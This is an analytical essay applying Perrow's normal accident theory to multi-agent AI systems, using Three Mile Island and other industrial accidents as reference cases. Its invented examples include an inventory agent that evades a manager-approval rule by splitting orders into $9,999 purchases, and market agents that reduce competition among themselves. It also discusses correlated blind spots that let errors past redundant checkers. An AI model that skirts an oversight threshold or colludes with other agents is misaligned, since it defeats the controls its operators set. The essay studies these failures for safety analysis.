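# Normal accident theory and AI agent systems: failures in which no component has failed

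## Perrow's theory of system accidents

Normal accident theory explains why certain technologies have serious accidents that investigators cannot trace to one broken part or one careless person. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and set it out in full in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. According to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*, he had never thought about industrial accidents before a US government commission asked him to join its inquiry into the plant.

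Perrow's theory concerns two properties of a system. Interactive complexity is the degree to which the parts affect one another in ways that are unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible to the people running it. Coupling is how quickly and unavoidably a change in one part changes another. Perrow argued that in a system with high complexity and tight coupling, small failures will eventually combine into a large accident, however hard people try to prevent it.

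Perrow wrote about reactors, ships and chemical plants, but some recent software may share the two properties. An AI agent is a language model that plans and uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to carry out a task over several steps. An agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or share data, together with the software that connects them. Its topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which others, and in what order. For example, in a chain each agent hands its work to the next, while in a star one agent assigns work to all the others.

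The theory starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. The updated edition of *Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999) sorts what can fail into six groups: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and environment. Builders know that things fail, so they add backups and alarms, which handle single failures well. Problems arise when two or more failures interact in a way that nobody foresaw.

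Perrow introduces the idea with an example, retold in Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, of someone trying to get to an interview. The coffee pot cracks, the keys are left behind a locked door, the spare key is out on loan, the neighbour's car has a dead generator and a strike has stopped the buses. Each failure is trivial and has a backup, but the backups have failed too. Perrow says the cause was the way seemingly unrelated things had become linked that morning, with no time left to find another way, rather than any single failure, which is what most people would blame.

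### Failed parts and unforeseen interactions

Perrow defines "incident" and "accident" more narrowly than everyday usage does. He divides any system into four levels: parts (a valve), units (a steam generator), subsystems (the secondary cooling loop) and the system as a whole. Damage that stays within a part or unit is an incident, while damage that reaches a subsystem or the whole system is an accident. In a component failure accident, the first of two kinds, one or more parts, units or subsystems fail in a sequence that the designers had anticipated. A dam collapse is an example, because engineers understand what follows the initial failure even if they can't stop it. The second kind, system accidents, "involve the unanticipated interaction of multiple failures" (Perrow, quoted in *Book Review*, a long summary of the 1984 edition for students at Ohio University). Both kinds begin with the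 failure of a part, but in a system accident nobody had foreseen how the failures would combine.

Retellings of the theory often leave out the word "failures". The anonymous essay *when accidents are normal* describes Perrow as asking how "normal operations" could combine into catastrophe, and RVS's *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* attributes such accidents to interactions of parts instead of failures of parts. Accidents in which every part worked are a different, stricter category. Nancy Leveson, a systems engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named them component interaction accidents. In a passage from her book quoted in *System safety* (2018), she expands the usual idea of what can cause harm to include component interaction accidents as well as component failure accidents, and concludes that safety is a problem of control more than of reliability.

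The standard example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. When the craft unfolded its landing legs during descent, the movement produced brief spurious signals in the sensors. Engineers expected this noise, and it was not a fault in the legs. The software took the signals to mean touchdown, as its programmers had been told they would, and shut the engines off too early. The craft fell to the surface of Mars. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, but the designers had overlooked how the legs would affect the engine control.

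Perrow's definitions assume that something breaks, as Leveson and colleagues point out. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) makes the same observation in a footnote. Perrow may have added to the confusion in a 2001 encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, which describes the purest system accident as one in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. This description clears people of blame, but small failures are still part of the accident.

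The line between the two notions also depends on what is counted as a component. Perrow includes design among the components that can fail, and the designers of the Mars Polar Lander missed an interaction, so by his definition a component failed. Leveson compares each physical part and each program with its written specification, and all of them met it. Describing an accident as "without a failed component" therefore means little unless the author defines what counts as a component and what standard it had to meet.

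The word "normal" also causes misunderstanding. Perrow means that the vulnerability is inherent in the system, as mortality is in people, not that system accidents are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes, and he calls system accidents uncommon and even rare. *Book Review* reports his rough estimates for American nuclear plants, which reported about 3,000 events to the regulator each year. He took 90 per cent of these to be incidents. He thought that perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the remaining 300 or so were system accidents, which makes 15 to 30 a year, hardly any of them known to the public.

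Most famous disasters are therefore poor evidence for the theory, as Perrow himself said. In the encyclopedia entry, he concludes that none of four well-known cases was truly a system accident: the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in all four. He adds that a disaster on Bhopal's scale also takes a good deal of bad luck, such as an unfavorable wind and people living nearby who had no warning. US officials counted 17 releases in 20 years that had Bhopal's potential but lacked the other conditions. A count of deaths, or even of accidents, is little help in judging whether Perrow is right, because his theory is about the kind of accident that occurs. It claims that where complexity is high and coupling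 is tight, some accidents will arise from combinations of failures that better parts and better training would not have prevented.

### Three Mile Island

The accident that led Perrow to his theory began on 28 March 1979 in the second of the plant's two reactors. The reactor's core heated water in a primary loop, where high pressure kept the water liquid. This water heated clean water in a secondary loop, turning it into steam that drove a turbine. A unit called the condensate polisher kept the secondary water pure. *Book Review* lists the events of the accident with their times.

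A small leak in the polisher, perhaps a cupful of water, probably set off a false signal that stopped two pumps in the secondary loop. The turbine shut down, and heat stopped leaving the reactor by its usual route. Emergency pumps started as designed, and an operator checked that they were running. But they were running against two valves that a crew had closed for a routine test two days earlier and never reopened. Two lights on the control panel could have shown this, but a repair tag hanging from a switch hid one of them, and nobody noticed the closed valves for eight minutes.

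With no heat leaving through the secondary loop, temperature and pressure rose in the primary loop. Control rods slid into the core and stopped the chain reaction, but used fuel keeps giving off heat for days. A relief valve opened, as designed, to let out the excess pressure. When the pressure had come down, the control system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the operators' panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed, because the light registered only the signal to the valve and nothing measured the valve's actual position. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and 32,000 gallons of coolant, about a third of the total, drained through it.

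All four failures (the false signal, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light) happened within thirteen seconds. According to Perrow, three had occurred before and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device, which seems to mean the light. Operators would have easily handled any one of them alone.

The operators' next decision did the most damage. High-pressure pumps had begun to force cold water into the reactor, which needed it. The pressurizer, a tank attached to the primary loop, held half water and half steam, and the steam cushioned the pipes against shocks. If the tank filled with water, or "went solid", a shock could burst a pipe. The operators had learnt in training to avoid this, so when they saw the pressurizer filling up, they cut back the flow of cold water. The core was already losing coolant through a valve they believed was shut,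 and now it lost the replacement water too.

In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow uses the operators' later testimony to explain why they could not see what was happening. The control room had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they had to infer it from the level in the pressurizer, which became misleading when steam formed in the core. Reactor pressure was falling while the water level in the pressurizer was rising, a combination that even an official of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, found mysterious. Readings from the relief valve's drain pipe might have revealed the leak, but the valve had already been leaking for weeks, so the readings were no longer informative. So many alarms sounded that the operators turned some off. The computer's printer jammed and at one point ran an hour and a half behind events. Each reading had an ordinary explanation,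 which the staff accepted. When a pressure spike appeared, for example, they attributed it to a faulty instrument, which was a sensible guess because other instruments were failing.

About two hours in, someone who had just arrived noticed what the others had missed. By the end, more than half the core had melted. Hot metal in the core had reacted with water to make hydrogen, which exploded 33 hours into the accident. The explosion put the containment building under half the load it was designed to withstand. The building held, and there was no disastrous release of radioactivity.

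The cause of the accident was immediately disputed. The manufacturer blamed the operators. The President's Commission spread the blame widely but put the operators' actions first. A consultant's report to the regulator found that poor equipment design, presentation of information and training had caused the human errors. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the debate, quotes Perrow's verdict: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

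His evidence for that is good on the conduct of the operators, whose worst mistake was a standard procedure, but weaker on whether the interaction was really unanticipated. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection of water. The plant was running at about nine per cent of its power, and they found the fault in time. Two engineers, working separately, gave warnings before Three Mile Island, but neither warning reached the people who needed it. One, at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo asking the company to warn its customers. The other, at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, described the dynamics of the later accident in great detail in a report that reached the regulator sixteen months before it happened.

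Perrow replies that a warning is easy to recognise only afterwards. The regulator received about 2,000 event reports a year, and experts at the manufacturer disagreed about whether the memo's advice was safe. After the accident the company sent the advice to all its customers, but within months the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant and were changed back to something close to the old ones. This is the strongest point in his reply, because it suggests that no single rule covered every kind of leak. His definition still has a weakness, because he never quite settles whose foresight counts. The operators had not anticipated the interaction, but a few engineers elsewhere had, at least in part.

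Three Mile Island does not meet the stricter standard that no component failed, because a valve stuck and a maintenance crew had left two others shut. It was a system accident in Perrow's sense but not a component interaction accident in Leveson's.

### Complex and linear interactions

Most interactions in any system are what Perrow calls linear, meaning that they follow the planned order of production or that people can at least see and understand them. If a crane's cable snaps while its load hangs over a boiler, the interaction is linear even though nobody planned it, because the operator knows what is about to happen. Complex interactions are those that nobody planned, or that people planned but have since forgotten, and that operators cannot see or cannot understand in time.

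*Normal Accidents* illustrates this with a tanker, the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi near New Orleans. Some charts showed the wreck in the wrong place, and its listed depth dated from a time when the river was high. The scrape opened a small gash in a cargo tank where it adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the warmth thinned it and more flowed in. Eventually it reached a seal around a shaft that ran into the engine room. There it evaporated into an explosive gas, and a spark set it off. The crew fought the fire with water, which spread the oil. Hours later a trained team opened a door, heard explosions and withdrew, thinking that the oil was still producing gas. The explosions came from three nearly empty gas bottles that someone had reasonably stored behind the door until full ones came. The cargo tank and the engine room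 had no function in common and were connected only by being near each other.

Perrow recognises complex interactions by eight features, the first of which is nearness. The table pairs each feature with its linear opposite. Most of the examples come from his book and from *Book Review*.

| Complex | Linear | Example of the complex feature |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated parts close together | Parts spaced apart | Oil from the tanker's cargo tank reached the engine room through the pump room between them |
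| Common-mode connections (several parts depend on one thing) | Dedicated connections | At the Rancho Seco plant in California in 1978, an operator dropped a light bulb, and the short circuit disabled several sensors and controls together |
| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | A chemical plant heats one stage of its process with waste heat from another |
| Few substitutes for people and materials | Easy substitution | Specialists cannot fill in for one another as workers in simpler jobs can |
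| Unfamiliar or unintended feedback loops | Few feedback loops | At Three Mile Island, less injected water meant more steam in the core, and the steam kept up the reading that had led operators to cut the water |
| Many controls that affect one another | Separate controls with one purpose each | Extra feedwater at the Dresden 2 plant near Chicago got into the steam lines, so that working one relief valve sent out a shock that forced safety valves open |
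| Indirect information | Direct information | Reactor operators had to infer the water level in the core |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding | Engineers at a chemical plant learned only after a catastrophic failure that cutting fuel pressure did not always change the temperature at the outlet |

Complexity in Perrow's sense doesn't depend on advanced technology or size. An aircraft factory is very intricate but mostly linear, while a university is complex even though it runs no industrial process. Perrow also insists that the difference between complex and linear systems is one of degree. Even in complex systems, few interactions are complex. *Book Review* illustrates the contrast with figures that were not measured: interactions are perhaps 90 per cent linear in complex systems and 99 per cent linear in linear ones. Perrow gives no weights for the eight features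 and no rule for combining them, so two careful people could score the same plant differently.

### Tight and loose coupling

Coupling determines what happens after failures interact. A loosely coupled system has slack (spare time, stock, capacity or alternative routes) that lets it absorb a disturbance. In a tightly coupled system, the disturbance reaches the next part before anyone has understood it. Perrow lists six characteristics of tight coupling.

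| Tight coupling | Loose coupling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Delays are possible | The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes; other designs gave operators 15 or 30 |
| Steps come in a fixed order | The order can change | Advanced university courses build on earlier ones, whereas students take general courses in almost any order |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Alternative methods exist | A hydroelectric dam offers few ways of working; a carmaker can change materials or contract out a subsystem |
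| Little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Slack is possible | A loosely coupled factory can reject faulty goods and keep running |
| Buffers and backups exist only if designers provided them | Others turn up by luck | A nuclear plant relies on emergency coolant pumps and an emergency supply of coolant |
| Designers must plan substitutions in advance | People can improvise them | A university can find another teacher for a class, or another dean |

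The last two features matter most for recovery. Improvisation is rare in a tightly coupled system, but at Three Mile Island the staff used two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core. One soon failed, and the other ran for days. Loose coupling carries its own risk, because designers who rely on luck and improvisation tend to leave out even obvious safety devices.

People can tighten coupling without changing the machinery. The captain of the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker bound for Wales, had to catch a high tide or wait five days for the next one deep enough for his ship. He also needed a few hours beforehand to shift oil between tanks, which would reduce the ship's draught by two inches. To save about six hours, he took a passage through the Scilly Islands at full speed. Fishing boats delayed his turn. Six minutes later he found that he had overshot the channel and ordered the wheel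 hard over, but he had left the steering on automatic, and by the time he corrected that it was too late. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. In Perrow's reading, the schedule used up the slack and moved an ordinary voyage towards the dangerous end of both scales.

Loose coupling also has drawbacks in Perrow's account. In his 1981 article, he notes that the nuclear industry was loosely coupled, with dozens of plants, several manufacturers and a regulator each occupied with its own affairs. This protected each plant from trouble at the others, but it also kept the news from Davis-Besse from reaching Three Mile Island. Closer links between these organizations would have carried the warning, but it would have been lost among thousands of others.

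The two properties are less clearly separate than the tables suggest. Perrow's 1981 article used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as two names for one thing, and he distinguished them only in the book. Dulac and colleagues define them separately but remark that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. In practice the two often occur together, because designers adopt both for efficiency. The informative cases are systems with only one of them, such as a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, or a dam, which is tightly coupled but linear. When an accident-prone system has both, we cannot tell from that alone which one did the harm.

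Perrow later narrowed the theory's scope because of what happened at the turn of the year 2000, when many people feared that computers unable to read the new date would cause one another to fail. Many systems did fail, including cash machines, traffic lights and power plants, but each failed alone. He credited the long preparation, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He wrote in the encyclopedia entry that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, such as one plant or one aircraft. A looser web of overlapping connections may link such systems, and people in it find ways around a failure that engineers had not planned for them to use.

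### The chart of industries

Perrow combined the two properties in a chart, with interactions running from linear on the left to complex on the right and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top. He placed industries and organizations in the four resulting quadrants by judgment. The table lists the main ones.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport, some continuous processing (bread, drugs) | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions, military early warning |
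| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, trade schools, single-purpose agencies such as the post office | Universities, research and development firms, welfare agencies and others with several goals, mining |

System accidents belong to the upper right quadrant, where interactions are complex and coupling is tight. A dam accident can kill thousands of people, but it is a component failure accident because the dam itself breaks. Tight coupling then spreads the damage. Universities often produce unexpected interactions, but they are loosely coupled, so people have time to deal with the harmful ones. In linear, loosely coupled work, things go wrong in familiar ways and people fix them.

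Placements near the middle are less certain. Perrow put air traffic control close to the centre because separate lanes and rules about distance between aircraft had loosened its coupling over the years. He described mining as only slightly more complex than linear, and by 2001 he was listing it among the linear systems. Others dispute several more placements. The chart also leaves out how much harm a system can do, which Perrow treats as a third consideration because it determines whether a system accident is a nuisance or a catastrophe.

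### Why safety devices can backfire

Perrow objects to adding backups, an engineer's natural response to these problems, because each backup is another part with its own ways of failing and its own connections to the rest of the system. On one of the Ranger probes, which the United States sent to the Moon in the 1960s, a short in a testing circuit, itself a safety device, had drained the power supply by the time the craft arrived. The engineer who told the story concluded that more redundancy creates more chances for a device to go off when it should not. Similarly, the owners of Three Mile Island had installed the light after an earlier failure of the same valve, and it led the operators to believe that the valve was shut.

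A backup can also fail along with the part it backs up. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason. E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety* whose work Perrow relies on, concluded that such failures come from adding complexity to a design, and that the proposed fixes were all "more of the same". On the Challenger shuttle, two rubber rings, one behind the other, sealed a joint in a booster rocket. As Leveson and colleagues recount, the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second. Officials had been more willing to risk launching in the cold because they believed the second ring would hold.

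Some of the best-known cases of safety systems contributing to accidents are weaker evidence for Perrow's theory than they seem, because he does not class them as system accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium broke loose inside the Fermi reactor near Detroit, blocked the flow of coolant and let part of the core melt. A safety committee had insisted on the part, and it did not appear on the blueprints. A safety device therefore caused the accident, but Perrow classes it as a component failure accident. Princeton University Press's description of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where the test of a new safety system helped bring about the meltdown, but Perrow does not count that as a system accident either.

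The material is also biased, because a backup that works leaves no accident to write up. A collection of accidents therefore cannot show whether safeguards cause more harm than they prevent. Perrow concedes part of this in his 1981 article, where he says that most things that go wrong do not matter because backups are plentiful. The argument does not establish that redundancy makes things worse overall. It supports the narrower claim that added safeguards protect against the failures their designers anticipated but also widen the range of unforeseen combinations. This applies to safeguards that add parts and connections, not to measures that remove them.

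### The dilemma of control

Perrow also argues that tight coupling and complex interactions place opposite demands on how such a system is run. Tight coupling calls for central control because events move fast and in a fixed order, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. They must be able to prescribe a response in advance and have everyone carry it out at once. Complex interactions call for decentralized control because the people nearest to a strange combination of small failures notice it first. They need the freedom to investigate, question their instructions and try something else.

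This causes little difficulty in three of the four quadrants. A dam can have central control, a university can leave decisions to its departments, and a post office can use either arrangement. A nuclear plant needs both at once. At Three Mile Island, the operators had to decide whether to cut the flow from the injection pumps before anyone could know what sort of leak they were facing. The decision could not wait for discussion, and the rule headquarters had supplied for such situations was wrong in this case.

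Perrow found the same disagreement in the American space programme. Engineers wanted automatic systems and ground controllers to run the early capsules, with the astronaut as little more than a passenger. They argued that people close to a disturbance act too slowly and understand too little. Other organizational theorists held that the person on the spot is best placed to act. Both sides drew new arguments from each unexplained fault in flight.

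Perrow thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an organisation to be centralised and decentralised at the same time. Most of the risky systems he studied were too centralised. He attributed this to the preferences of designers and managers, although he granted that a quick central response to failure has real advantages. The only solution he saw was a massive redesign that would make interactions more linear and coupling looser but reduce efficiency. He recommended abandoning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once and that nobody would redesign or sharply scale back. Researchers who have studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control reply that some organisations already run hazardous systems safely by moving between central and local control as the situation demands.

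## What the theory predicts for densely connected agent systems

Perrow drew up his lists of features for industrial plants, ships and organisations, so applying them to AI requires finding counterparts in software. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, made a detailed attempt before today's language-model agents existed. He argued that AI systems meet all the relevant criteria for normal accidents. Their workings are opaque, operators can only infer their feedback loops, and they act faster than people can intervene. He thought it plausible that many AI applications are more prone to such accidents than nuclear power is. He made an exception for decisions that people carry out slowly, because there is time to spot errors. For example, a biased program that advises on prison sentences does real harm, but human organisations act on its advice at their own pace. Maas uses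 Perrow's term "common-mode" loosely, for failures whose origin is hard to locate rather than for a shared dependence.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned Perrow's chart into a rating table. An analyst scores the coupling around an AI component and the complexity of its interactions, then reads off the risk of a system accident, from low (loose and linear) to catastrophic (tight and complex). A robot vacuum cleaner's movement around the house, which could do perhaps $200 of damage, is rated medium risk. The table isn't evidence for the theory, because it is built on the assumption that the two properties produce accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy also recommend more central control for any system rated medium or worse, to loosen its coupling and make its interactions more linear, which is inconsistent with their earlier statement that centralisation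 tightens coupling.

Work on language-model agents makes similar arguments. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Gradient Institute in Australia, starts from the premise that "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents". It lists six ways in which agents under one organisation's control can fail together, and illustrates each with an invented case. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies both Perrow's theory and system safety to AI, and notes that accidents can happen when every component follows its specification. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does not clearly separate that point from Perrow's, because it describes components that appear to work as intended and accidents that arise from minor failures in the same sentence.

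Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses a proposal that agents should respond first when a company's software breaks and call a person only when they cannot fix it. He expects this to work in many cases, but he worries about a complex incident in which the agents' attempted repairs make things worse before any person joins in. The staff would then have to understand both the original fault and the effects of the repairs, perhaps while the agents kept attempting repairs. Hochstein does not mention Perrow, but his scenario resembles Three Mile Island, where the operators' standard response to a confusing fault did the most damage.

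None of these works shows that a particular agent system is prone to system accidents. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine how AI failures might grow into catastrophes, and they require a separate argument for each step from the first failure to the final harm. Applying Perrow's theory requires the same care. It is not enough to say that AI is complex, because deployments differ so much in which interactions they allow. For *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in several industries and found that few had deliberately connected their agents by mid-2026. Some customer-facing systems passed work through several stages, but often only one agent was active at a time, and it handed the whole original request to the next. Perrow would call that arrangement linear. The exceptions were coding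 tools that start several worker agents in parallel, and the agents of different employees, which may interact through shared documents, calendars or code.

### Where agents interact in complex ways

Perrow's first sign of complexity is nearness, as when oil from a tanker's cargo tank reached the engine room. Software agents have no position in space, but shared memory has the same effect. An agent that writes to a common file may influence any agent that later reads it, including one with an unrelated task. Reid and colleagues therefore count a shared file as a link, like a direct message. *The CASE Framework* (2026) calls this kind of coordination through a shared environment stigmergy. A diagram of the messages between agents can omit these links.

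Agents that run on the same language model have common-mode connections, and Reid and colleagues (2025) report that sharing a model is the usual arrangement. In one of their hypothetical cases, five agents adapted from one base model check transactions for fraud. Fraudsters find phrasing that the model misreads, so all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Using different base models gives only partial protection, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods.

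Agent systems also have interconnected subsystems and feedback loops. An agent that processes new employees has to work with others that set up computer access and pay. In another of the 2025 report's invented cases, one agent keeps products in stock while a second tries to reduce the money tied up in inventory. The second delays orders, so the first marks every order as critical. The second then demands a manager's approval for orders above $10,000, and the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The case also illustrates Perrow's point about controls that affect one another, since the approval rule changed the behaviour it was meant to check.

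Free-text messages, which are not on Perrow's list, easily produce interactions that nobody planned. Conventional programs often reject input in the wrong format, but an agent that receives an ambiguous sentence may fill in the missing details and carry on. Reid and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a power grid and reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout.

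Operators' information is indirect too. They can read what agents write, but not the computation behind it, and a log of a message doesn't show how the next agent interpreted it. Asking the agent for an explanation may not help. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that people confidently invent wrong reasons for their own actions, and warn that a misleading explanation is worse than a bare signal that something is wrong. An agent's report that a task is complete may be no more reliable than the valve light at Three Mile Island. Researchers also have a limited understanding of the underlying process, since they cannot yet reliably predict a language model's behaviour from its internal workings.

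Agent systems clearly lack only one of Perrow's eight features, the shortage of substitutes. An operator can start another copy of an agent in moments, or give the same instructions to a different model. A new copy can replace an agent that has crashed, but it has the same blind spots as the original.

### Where coupling is tight and where it is loose

Coupling varies far more from one agent system to another. For each of Perrow's six features, the table gives an arrangement that tightens coupling and one that loosens it.

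| Sign of tight coupling | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| Processing cannot wait | Agents act on each message within seconds | The software can pause a run and save its state |
| Steps come in a fixed order | Each agent in a chain needs the previous one's output | A coordinating agent can reorder or repeat steps |
| Only one method works | Every route uses the same tool or database | An agent can plan another approach and try it |
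| Little slack | Deadlines and budgets leave no room for a second attempt | Spare time and spare copies are cheap |
| Backups exist only by design | Nobody arranged for saved versions or human approval | People happen to see the work before it takes effect |
| Substitutions need planning | Only one agent has the necessary permissions | Another model can take over with the same instructions |

The biggest difference from a nuclear plant is that engineers can often return software to an earlier state. They can stop a run, restore the files as they were an hour earlier and replay the steps to find out what happened. But rollback cannot undo effects outside the system, such as a payment or an email. A replay may also take a different course, since language models usually generate text partly at random. Above all, somebody has to notice the problem. In a silent failure, a failed run gives no immediate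 sign that anything went wrong, so engineers may not try to recover.

Williams and Yampolskiy say that timely intervention depends on the delay before an AI's output takes effect, how visible the system's state is, how attentive people are, and whether they can correct the problem. They rate correctability as high if operators can switch the AI off without disrupting everything else, or if a backup can take over quickly. Agent systems may do well on correctability but badly on the other three factors. Reid and colleagues observe that a failure can spread through agents faster than people can react, and that a flaw in an agent's design recurs in every copy.

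Agent systems therefore do not all belong in the same place on Perrow's chart. A group of agents that drafts a research summary for a person to review is complex but loosely coupled, like a university. Agents that can change live computer systems without approval belong closer to the nuclear plant. Perrow later took the view that his theory suits single hard-wired systems, so it applies better to an integrated system inside one company than to a loose population of agents on the open web.

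### Two agents that follow their instructions

Suppose a factory has two agents that share a list of open orders. The purchasing agent is told to order 500 air filters whenever the total in stock and on the list falls below 500. The records agent is told to move any order with no activity for 14 days to the archive. The factory uses only a few filters a week. Its supplier delivers within ten days, so filter orders always arrive before the records agent would archive them.

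Then the company changes to a cheaper supplier that delivers in 60 days. The purchasing agent places an order on day 0. On day 14 the records agent archives it, and the purchasing agent, finding too few filters on the list, orders again. The same thing happens on days 28, 42 and 56. When the first delivery arrives on time on day 60, the company has bought 2,500 filters instead of 500.

Both agents followed their instructions, the supplier kept to its contract and the software worked. Judged by the written instructions, this was a component interaction accident, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The harm came from a feedback loop through shared memory. The coupling was loose, since two weeks passed between orders and anyone who looked at the account could have stopped the loop. If the archive rule had taken effect after 14 minutes instead of 14 days, the same two agents would have placed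 about a hundred orders in the first day.

A reviewer could still say that a component failed. The purchasing agent should have checked why it was ordering the same filters for the fifth time, or the records agent should have checked whether the goods had arrived. Perhaps the manager who changed supplier should have reviewed the rules. These complaints are reasonable, though hindsight makes them look obvious. The lander's software could be compared with a detailed specification, but an agent typically has a few sentences of instructions and is expected to use good judgment for everything they leave out. If poor judgment counts as a component failure, almost any harmful act does too, and almost no accident can occur without a failed component.

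The published examples have the same weakness. Reid and colleagues attribute the imagined blackout to a gap between two meanings of "stable" and say that no error caused it. But the announcement agent told residents to use power normally when nobody had told it that this was safe, and another reader could call that an error. In a further case, an inventory agent buys heavily on a forecast of high demand while a pricing agent uses the same forecast to raise prices by 250 per cent, and the goods do not sell. The report classes this as a failure to model what other agents will do, which sounds like a defect in the agents, although each pursued the objective its owner had given it.

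An essay on AIhub traces every supposedly autonomous failure to human decisions about permissions, training and deployment. This is a useful reminder that people remain responsible, but tracing failures to human decisions doesn't distinguish interaction accidents from other kinds, because it would be possible for every failure. Reid and colleagues hold that some outcomes have no single point of failure. Asking another AI to judge is unlikely to settle a particular case, because studies cited in *EAIR* (2026) found even strong models unreliable at identifying the agent or step to blame.

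A fairer method is to write down the standard before the run and judge each agent only on what it could see at the time. Williams and Yampolskiy add the precaution of repeating the analysis with different dividing lines between the AI and the rest of the system. Reviewers also tend to confuse whether an agent breached its standard with whether a better agent would have prevented the harm. A more perceptive purchasing agent might well have queried the second order, but that would not make the original agent faulty, just as a driver is not always at fault for a crash that a brilliant driver could have avoided.

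### Pairs, links and shared blind spots

The factory's managers could have found the problem by comparing two instructions. Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical as agents are added, because n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five agents form 10 pairs, and fifty form 1,225. If one pair in a thousand had a harmful combination of instructions, a system of five agents would probably have none, while a system of fifty would have about 1.2 on average. This calculation leaves out harm that requires three or more agents.

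Fifty agents form 1,225 possible pairs, but a system has that many links only if every agent can message every other. Fifty agents arranged in a chain or a star have 49 links. Shared memory complicates the count, because if each of the fifty agents connects to a common file, any of them can affect any other through just fifty connections.

The value of extra checkers depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 1 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.01 per cent of errors (1 per cent of 1 per cent) get past both. Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a blind spot in the model they share. Those errors, 0.1 per cent of all errors, get past both. The remaining misses, 0.9 per cent for each checker, coincide by chance on about 0.008 per cent of errors. In total, about 0.11 per cent of errors get past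 both checkers, roughly eleven times as many as if their misses were independent.

| Number of checkers | Errors per million that pass all of them, if independent | The same, if a tenth of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | about 1,080 |
| 3 | 1 | about 1,000 |

A second checker is worthwhile in both columns. A third checker with the same blind spot adds almost nothing, and reducing the shared tenth would help far more. The one-tenth figure is illustrative, and the real share has to be measured.

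### Density and tightness

In Perrow's account, coupling depends on slack, and alternative routes are a form of slack, so adding links between agents does not necessarily tighten coupling. A new link can carry an error to another agent, but it can also provide a second source of information or a way around an agent that has stopped. Writers on AI often equate dense connections with tight coupling. Williams and Yampolskiy define coupling partly by the number and strength of connections, so a densely connected system counts as tightly coupled, though they also say that sparsely connected systems are less robust.

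Link density and tightness of coupling can easily vary independently. A chain of five agents in which each acts at once on the previous agent's output has few links and tight coupling. Fifty agents that read a shared noticeboard once a day, after a person has reviewed it, have dense links and loose coupling. Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics mentioned in *The CASE Framework*, describes how link density affects the distance a disturbance can travel. Coupling affects how quickly the disturbance arrives and whether anything can absorb it on the way. If an experiment adds links and removes delays at the same time, researchers cannot tell which change caused the harm.

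### Four predictions that could fail

Perrow's theory implies that interaction failures will persist as individual agents improve. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesises a strong version of this, in which even perfect alignment of each agent cannot prevent failures of the whole system when feedback, topology and collective incentives dominate. Nobody has perfectly aligned agents to test this on, but a weaker version is testable. If developers put better models into an unchanged arrangement, interaction failures should fall more slowly than other failures. The prediction is wrong if both fall at the same rate, which is possible because better agents may ask what "stable" means or question a repeated order. Some interactions could instead get worse as agents become more capable. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes market agents that reduce competition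 between them, each by faithfully pursuing its assigned goal. More skilful agents might do this more effectively.

Interaction failures should also become more common as the number of links rises. A fair test changes only the links and keeps the agents, task and delays fixed, because adding agents also adds parts that can fail. If failures stay level or decline, either the new links carried few harmful interactions or they provided alternative routes that prevented at least as many failures as the links caused. The link count alone would then be a poor measure of complexity.

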